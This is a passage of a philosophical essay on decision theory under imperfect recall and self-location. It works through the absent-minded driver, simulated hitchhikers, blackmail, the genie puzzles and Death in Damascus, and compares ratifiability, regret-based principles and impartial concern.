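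Suppose first that they all want the highest total for the group. The expected total is 2q − 1 − 9q², which is highest at q = 1/9. Each sleeper who wakes then has a credence of 1/2 that she is the first. If she is, pressing button 2 gets her candy instead of a shock, a gain of 2, but exposes the other nine to an expected loss of 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the group gains 1. If she is not the first, the group loses 1 when she presses button 2. Her expected gain for the group from pressing it is therefore zero, and she has no reason to depart from the policy.

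If the sleepers are selfish, this policy is not ratifiable. At q = 1/9, button 1 is worth −1/2 to a sleeper and button 2 is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so she presses button 2. She is indifferent only when her credence in being first is 1/3, which requires q = 2/9. The theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns a single player with one set of payoffs, and these are ten players who each ignore the others' losses. Before anyone falls asleep, the policy with q = 2/9 is worth −0.1 to each of them, the same as if everyone always pressed button 1. The group's best policy is worth about −0.089 each.

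Sleepers who remember their names can do better still. If they agree that only Alice will press button 2, the expected total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, compared with about −0.89 for the best shared probability. Gilboa's two agents had this same advantage over the driver. When the players' interests conflict, we can still look for a policy that each instance would keep to. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the multiself approach to several players and prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

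Suppose there is a 99% chance that the driver simulates the hitchhiker in town with the payment due, and gives the real hitchhiker a lift only if the simulated one pays. In the other 1% of cases, the driver gives him a lift without simulating him first. Suppose also that the simulated hitchhiker cares about what happens to the real one.

If he expects to pay, N is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, and his credence in being the simulation is 0.99/1.99, or about 49.7%. Refusing would cost the real hitchhiker 950 if this is the simulation and save him 50 if it is not. The expected change from refusing is (−0.99 × 950 + 1 × 50)/1.99, or about −447, so paying is ratifiable. If he expects to refuse, his credence in being the simulation is 99%, because the real hitchhiker reaches town only when the driver doesn't check. If this is the simulation, paying this once would get the real hitchhiker into town, where he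 would refuse and have 1,000. If it is not, paying would cost him 50. The expected gain from paying is 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 50 = 989.5, so refusing is not ratifiable.

The result reverses if the driver forecasts without simulating the hitchhiker. Everyone with the input is then a real person who has already arrived and saves 50 by refusing. Refusing is therefore ratifiable and paying is not, even though paying still has the higher ex ante value. The result also reverses if the simulated hitchhiker doesn't care what happens to the real one, since he then has nothing to gain by paying.

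A simulation does not always single out the right policy. Suppose the imperfect blackmailer also simulates the victim, and that he sends a threat if the simulated victim pays and in the 1% of cases where he doesn't check. A victim who expects to refuse has a 99% credence in being the simulation. Paying in the simulation would cause a threat to the real victim, who would refuse and lose 1,000, so refusing is ratifiable. For a victim who expects to pay, refusing would save 100 in the simulation and cost an extra 900 in reality. The expected change is (0.99 × 100 − 1 × 900)/1.99, or about −402, so paying is ratifiable as well. Refusing is still the better policy ex ante, but a victim who expects to pay has no reason to refuse on any one occasion.

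### How far simulations can stand in for predictions

Much depends on whether there is a simulated instance, so it would help to know which predictions we can redescribe as simulations. Cooper and colleagues study this question for any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They describe the dependence with a function F, where F(p) is the probability that this part of the environment takes a given action when the agent takes it with probability p.

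The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates, and 2 by defecting herself. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion is F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The same probability would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she might be any of six simulations or herself, with a credence of 1/7 in being herself. For a causal reasoner with these beliefs, the ratifiable policies are to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Ex ante, 0.88 is the best policy and 0.36 is the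 worst.

An exact replacement of this kind exists only if F can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. The function 4p(1 − p) doesn't meet this condition. It describes a predictor who is certain to act if the agent tosses a fair coin, and certain not to if the agent always makes the same choice. However many simulations the predictor runs, the coin-tossing agent might make the same choice in all of them, and the predictor then can't distinguish that agent from one who never varies.

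If F is continuous, so that tiny changes in the policy never cause a jump in the prediction, simulations can approximate F as closely as we like. The predictor runs many simulations and treats the observed frequencies as the agent's policy. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original problem.

If F also has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent doesn't need the series of approximations. It only needs to model how the prediction responds to slight changes in the policy it expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations altogether in a method they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. The more sharply a part of the environment responds to the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that part. Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable with these credences.

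In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea may be confused by medication, and Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion is √(0.8p + 0.1), which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. The new method gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora on one of her two occasions. Cooperating then gains her 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, which supports always cooperating, the best policy ex ante.

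The method fails when predictions can change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues consider theories that assign some credence to being an exact copy of the agent whenever the policy makes such a copy possible, and no credence to being an instance that the policy rules out. They prove that no such theory makes the best policy ratifiable in every problem.

A variant of Newcomb's problem, which is not their own example, shows how this can happen. Two predictors each approve an agent only if it is certain to take one box, and the million is missing only if both disapprove. Always taking one box is clearly the best policy. But suppose an agent following this policy thinks it might be one of the predictors' forecasts. If it is a forecast, switching to both boxes makes no difference, because the other predictor still approves. If it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains $1,000. So it takes both,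 whatever its credence in being a forecast.

Cooper and colleagues also show that their results require the agent and the parties that depend on it to randomise independently on each occasion. The agent must also be willing to believe that it might be something with a different input, which makes the results less plausible. They note that if twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear different coloured shoes, and each is certain which twin she is, causal reasoning no longer supports the best policy. If the hitchhiker's driver runs no simulation, causal reasoning recommends paying only if the hitchhiker, once he is in town with the money, has a credence of about one half that he is a forecast in the driver's mind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is bound to act as it does. Someone who thinks a forecast has no point of view will reject this suggestion,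 and causal reasoning will still recommend that the hitchhiker refuse to pay.

### How hard it is to find such a policy

A player who forgets nothing can find the best policy in time that grows manageably with the size of the game. Tewolde and colleagues show that when the player can forget, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always works. This holds even for games with a single input and at most three moves in a row. The ex ante value is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. They also show that any polynomial can be turned into a game, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial.

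Finding a policy that is merely ratifiable for a causal thirder appears to be easier. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these policies are exactly the points at which the standard first-order conditions for a maximum hold. One can look for them by starting from any policy and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises the ex ante value fastest. For a large group of games, they show that finding an approximate solution can't be NP-hard unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false. But it is still as hard as any problem in a class called continuous local search, for which no fast general method is known.

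Where the search ends depends on where it starts. In the version of the driver's problem with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a search that starts below p = 1/4 ends at always exiting, and one that starts above it ends at always continuing. For the simulated blackmail victim, the dividing point is a probability of paying of about 55%. Finding a ratifiable policy becomes harder again if the policy must also reach a given ex ante value. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for both causal thirders and evidential halfers.

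Their proof for approximate solutions doesn't cover games in which a policy can make an input extremely rare but still possible. An instance's expected gain from departing from the policy is the slope of the ex ante value divided by N. If the policy produces an input once in a million runs, N is one in a million, so an error of 0.001 in the slope becomes an error of 1,000 in the expected gain of an agent who receives that input. A policy can therefore be almost optimal ex ante and still give the few agents who receive the input strong reasons to depart from it.

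## Options that look right or wrong once chosen

Ratifiability depends on what a single instance would gain by departing from a policy. Leong instead judged choices by how they look to people who have just committed to one and learned nothing else. These people compare their result with what they would have had if everyone with their input had chosen otherwise and the predictor had foreseen it.

In the case of the 100 imperfect hitchhikers, anyone who reaches town is glad of his choice, whether they all paid or all refused. If they all paid, each has 950 and thinks it only 1% likely that he is number 100, whom the driver would have rescued anyway, so he would almost certainly have died if he had refused. If they all refused, the one man in town can infer that he is number 100 and that paying would have left him with 950 instead of 1,000.

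| Choice | Credence in being number 100 | Payoff | Expected payoff from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1% | 950 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Refuse | 100% | 1,000 | 950 |

In the Evil Genie puzzle with 999 clones, people regret whichever choice they make. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 1,000,000 for the prize, −1,000,000 for torture and −10 for the eggs, with non-existence set to 0.

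| Choice | Credence in being the original | Expected payoff | Expected payoff from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 0.1% | −998,000 | 0.001 × (−10) = −0.01 |
| Eggs | 100% | −10 | 1,000,000 |

A choice is self-approving if those who have just made it expect that they did better than they would have by choosing otherwise, and self-condemning if they expect that they did worse. Both choices are self-approving in the hitchhiker case and self-condemning in the genie case. The genie result hardly depends on the value of non-existence, since people regret the prize as long as never existing is at least slightly better than torture.

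The complaint of someone who took the eggs resembles a principle that Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls Could-Have-Done-Better. The principle forbids an act if there is a specific alternative that you know would leave you better off. Taken strictly, it rules out the eggs and permits the prize, because someone who asks for the prize is only 99.9% sure of having done worse. It therefore favours almost certain torture over being pelted with eggs.

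Pruss (2023), in *avoiding regrets*, reports Clare Pruss's suggestion that we should avoid only final regrets. For example, a volunteer may regret an unpleasant job while doing it but be glad afterwards. The suggestion doesn't help with the genie, because the original who took the eggs has nothing more to learn, and 999 of the 1,000 who asked for the prize will regret it even more once they find out who they are. In Leong's version of the hitchhiker problem, those who reach town learn a week later whether the driver would have stopped for them anyway. Of these 100 people, only number 100 then regrets paying.

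### Who does the judging

A short calculation, which does not come from Leong, shows when both choices can be self-approving or self-condemning. Let uᵢ(X) be what person i gets when everyone in the class chooses X. Those who have chosen X judge it against Y by

D(X, Y) = Σ (uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)) / |R(X)|,

where the sum runs over the members of R(X). The choice of X is self-approving if this is positive and self-condemning if it is negative. If the class is fixed, the same people judge both options, so D(Y, X) = −D(X, Y). They can't be glad of both choices or regret both. That can happen only if the class depends on the choice.

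It happens when the people who are in the class either way disagree with those whom only one option brings in.

| Problem | In the class either way | In the class under one option | Option that brings them in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect hitchhiker | Number 100, who does better by refusing | 99 others, who do better by paying | Pay | Both self-approving |
| Imperfect blackmail | One victim, who does better by paying | 99 others, who do better by refusing | Pay | Both self-condemning |
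| Ten sleepers | The first to wake, who does better with button 2 | Nine others, who do better with button 1 | Button 2 | Both self-condemning |
| Evil Genie | The original, who does better with the prize | 999 clones, who do better with the eggs | Prize | Both self-condemning |

For example, if all 100 possible blackmail victims would pay, each loses 100, but they would have lost an average of 10 if they had all been people who refuse. If they would all refuse, only one is threatened, and he loses 1,000 and wishes they had all been people who pay. In the Dilution Genie problem, the original and the clones agree if non-existence counts as 0, so taking the larger sum is self-approving and taking the $10 is self-condemning.

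### Death in Damascus

Since at least 1978, philosophers have studied choices that people regret as soon as they make them. That year, Gibbard and Harper discussed the story of a man who met Death in Damascus, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Death tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions, and that he will survive only if the book names a city he isn't in.

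Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let the predictions be 90% reliable. If the man decides on Aleppo, he becomes 90% confident that Death will be there. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10 and staying in Damascus is worth 90. If he decides to stay, the values are reversed. Solomon writes in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* that the man will regret his decision whatever he decides.

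Neither city is ratifiable. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines theories on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. The man's decision is self-frustrating in this sense, whereas the absent-minded driver's was self-reinforcing in the version where always exiting and always continuing were both ratifiable.

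The man in Damascus regrets his choice because he imagines going to the other city while the appointment book stays the same. If we suppose instead that the book would have changed with his choice, his chance of survival is 10% in either city and he has nothing to regret. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats problems of this kind as decisive objections to both evidential and causal decision theory, and argues for functional decision theory instead. A follower of functional decision theory lets the forecast vary with the choice, which removes the man's regret. But the forecasts in the genie's table already vary with the choice, and the regret remains.

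Choosing a city changes what the man believes about Death's plans, but he always knows who he is, and the same man judges either decision. Choosing between the prize and the eggs also changes who judges the decision. A thousand people, nearly all of them clones, look back on choosing the prize, while only the original looks back on choosing the eggs.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim. He argues that if a friend shared your values and initial beliefs but had more information, you should follow the friend's advice. Your later self is such a friend if she differs from you only in what she has learned. So you should desire an option now as strongly as you expect to desire it later.

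Arntzenius uses this against evidential decision theory. Mary faces a Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box, either $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The uncertain box alone is worth $9 by evidential reasoning, and both boxes together are worth $2, so she requests the uncertain box. Before anyone carries out her request, she sees what the boxes contain. Whatever she sees, she thinks taking both would be worth $1 more, and she could have foreseen this. A causal decision theorist would have preferred both boxes from the start.

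In a footnote, Arntzenius sets aside problems about beliefs concerning who or when one is, and the genie puzzle is one of these problems. The analogy with a friend also fails in this puzzle, because your choice determines which adviser you get, and the possible advisers have opposite interests. If you take the eggs, your later self is certainly the original and recommends the prize. If you ask for the prize, your later self is almost certainly a clone and recommends the eggs.

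Joyce (2009) separates two versions of the no-regrets principle. The strong version forbids any choice you know you will regret, so it forbids both the prize and the eggs. The weak version forbids such a choice only if you have an alternative you wouldn't regret, so it permits both. Neither version forbids either of the hitchhiker's choices. If we apply them to Leong's aftermath in this way, we can't use either version to choose between two options that are both self-approving or both self-condemning.

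Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act. Armendt, like Joyce, does not, because in a problem like Death in Damascus you would regret choosing either city. Armendt holds that causal decision theory recommends whichever act is best on your current beliefs. These beliefs may change as you deliberate, until you regard both acts as equally good and simply pick one.

### Tossing a coin

The man in Damascus could toss a fair coin to decide which city to be in. Armendt reports William Harper's argument that tossing the coin is ratifiable, although choosing either city outright is not. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, he is equally likely to be in either city, so the man can't improve his chances by choosing one outright.

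The coin helps only if Death can't foresee how it lands. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, gives dying a value of −10 and surviving 0. If Death foresees the result, tossing the coin means certain death and is worth −10. The man doesn't know where the coin will send him, so he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo therefore looks worth −5, which gives him a reason not to toss, although he would regret choosing either city. Paul Weirich described a version in which Death finds out that the man is randomising and comes for him wherever he is. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many unstable cases the proposal to randomise depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly.

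A coin can help with the genie too, under assumptions that Leong doesn't make. Suppose that you and any clones each toss a separate coin that says "prize" with probability p. The genie knows p but can't foresee any toss, and creates the 999 clones with probability p. A clone who asks for the prize gets tortured, while one who asks for the eggs gets only the eggs. If p is about 0.1%, there is on average one clone for each original, so a thirder thinks you are equally likely to be the original or a clone. Asking for the prize rather than the eggs gains you 1,000,010 if you are the original and loses you 999,990 if you are a clone. The gain and loss almost balance, so whichever request your coin gives, you have almost no reason to wish that you alone had made the other one.

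Now suppose the genie foresees how the original's coin will land, creates clones only if it lands on "prize", and makes their coins land the same way. Everyone who gets "prize" is then 99.9% likely to be a clone, and anyone who gets "eggs" is certainly the original. The coin only determines which row of the genie's table applies, and the regret in that row is as great as before. The hitchhiker doesn't need a coin, because he would be content with either choice.

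### Is there a best decision?

Leong tentatively concluded that the phrase "best decision" is meaningful only if the reference class is fixed. Individual, pairwise and overall averages all favor the eggs when there are 999 clones, but none of them resolves the original's complaint that he could have had the prize. The imperfect hitchhiker problem would have no real answer either, and Leong thought updateless decision theory would need significant changes.

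The hitchhiker case best supports this view, because each side has a complaint that the other can't easily dismiss. If everyone pays, number 100 can say that he lost 50 for the sake of 99 strangers. An updateless agent will answer that number 100 would have agreed to pay before he knew his number, but he can reply that he knows it now. If everyone refuses, 99 people die who would have lived. A defender of refusing can say that these people never reached town, but refusing kept them from reaching it.

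Comparing only the self-approving choices does not settle the matter. Weirich's *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* discusses a similar rule by Harper, which selects the option with the highest causal expected utility among those that are ratifiable. A corresponding rule for the hitchhiker would favor refusing, because the man who refuses gets 1,000 and those who pay get 950. This is the method of individual averages again, which leaves out the dead.

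If Leong's conclusion is right, however, it applies to far more than hitchhikers, because Leong also thinks that almost every choice changes the class. Almost no choice would then have a best answer, including whether to carry an umbrella. One could exempt small changes, since a few extra members can't reverse a large enough difference between two options. But that would replace the requirement of a fixed class with something closer to a requirement that every reasonable way of choosing whom to average over should favour the same option. The hitchhiker's choice fails this test, but the umbrella passes, as does the choice of the eggs, at least for the three kinds of average. The genie puzzle therefore has a best answer, unless regret alone can prevent it from having one.

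There are good reasons to doubt that regret shows a choice was wrong. Someone who insures a house that never burns down would have been richer without the insurance, but buying it wasn't a mistake. The original who took the eggs is in a stranger position, since he knows he is the original only because he took them. His regret is accurate, since he would have been better off asking for the prize. But nobody can use that knowledge to choose the prize, because almost everyone who chooses it is a clone.

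The regret of those who asked for the prize doesn't prove that the eggs are right, either. Armendt makes a similar point about Andy Egan's case in which Mary is considering shooting a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She expects to hit, but a brain lesion that causes people to shoot also makes them miss. Once she inclines towards shooting, she suspects that she has the lesion, and Egan concludes that shooting is irrational. Armendt replies that this stops her deliberation at an arbitrary point. If she then inclines against shooting, she has reason to think that she lacks the lesion and would hit. Likewise, anyone who argues that regret is a reason to switch from the prize to the eggs has to explain why it isn't then a reason to switch back.

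Insisting on a choice you won't regret can also leave you worse off. Schwarz imagines that the god Dionysos has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he expects you in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there for a mildly unpleasant orgy, worth −1, which you could have avoided by going to the other of the two. In Homs, another god will torture you. If Dionysos expects you in Homs, he will also release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus, so Homs is then worth −20 and the other cities −25. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, but people who choose it end up far worse off than those who accept the orgy. Schwarz is undecided, but allows that it may be rational to choose one of the other cities.

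A lack of regret doesn't show that a choice was good, either. Nobody in town regrets refusing to pay the driver, but the 99 people with the most reason to regret it are dead.

Even if no decision is best, the hitchhiker still has to pay or refuse. Schwarz lists several things we could say when no option is stable: that every option is irrational, that decision theory has no advice to give, that it is indeterminate which options are permitted, or that we need a backup rule. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions ought to cover as many cases as possible. Having no advice would leave the hitchhiker worse off. Suppose he regards both options as acceptable and tosses a coin, and a driver who is checking gives him a lift half the time. Beforehand, this is worth about 492 to him, compared with 950 if he always pays.

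### Caring about every future equally

Leong's other solution is to stop giving personal identity special importance. You would care no more about the experiences we usually call your own future than about anyone else's, and would try to maximise the total or average welfare of all future experiences. Leong said that none of the puzzles would then be a problem, but that this would be a radical change for most people.

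It would remove the conflict among the judges in the genie puzzle. The original who took the eggs would not wish he had asked for the prize, because one person's perfect life doesn't outweigh the torture of 999 others. A clone would agree, so it would no longer matter which of them you are. Someone who woke in a room of another colour would have the same reason to avoid the torture.

However, the proposal leaves open whether to maximise total or average welfare. Agents who maximise the total can still disagree with those who maximise the average about the Dilution Genie, and agents who maximise the total still need to know what counts as a life worth 0.

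Impartiality also changes the answer to the blackmail problem. An impartial agent cares about the blackmailer as much as about the victim, so they should be someone who pays, for the same reason as an agent who chose a policy before knowing which of the two they would be.

The proposal also doesn't cover every version of the hitchhiker problem. With 100 real hitchhikers, an impartial agent counts the 99 who would die if they all refused. But suppose there is one hitchhiker, who must have half their family executed in return for the lift, and a 1% chance that the driver isn't checking. A hitchhiker who refuses can infer, once in town, that the driver wasn't checking. The whole family is alive, and refusing keeps them alive. The deaths that a policy of refusing would usually cause belong to possibilities that didn't happen, so an agent who cares equally about everyone who exists gives those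 deaths no weight. To count them, the hitchhiker also has to judge the policy from before the driver arrived, as an updateless agent does.

Where the other people do exist, an agent can often be content with his choice while caring much less about them than about himself. Suppose the original gives each clone's welfare a weight of w and his own a weight of 1. Taking the eggs is worth −10 and asking for the prize is worth 1,000,000 − 999,000,000w, so he is content with the eggs once w is above about 0.1%. By the same method, hitchhiker number 100 is content to have paid if he gives each of the others a weight above about 0.05%. The blackmail victim who gets a threat anyway is content to have refused if w is above 1/11 (about 9%). The first of the ten sleepers needs the most concern for the others, because with button 1 she takes a shock and gives up a candy bar to spare nine people one shock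 each. She is content with it only if w is above 2/9 (about 22%).

But Leong introduced semi-clones to rule out even this much concern. A selfish agent gives no weight to strangers from other countries, and certainly none to people who murdered the agent's family. Full impartiality would require this agent to care about a murderer's future as much as their own, and to have no more reason to save for their own old age than for a stranger's. Someone who already accepts this no longer needs a reference class. But full impartiality doesn't tell a selfish agent which option is best for them.
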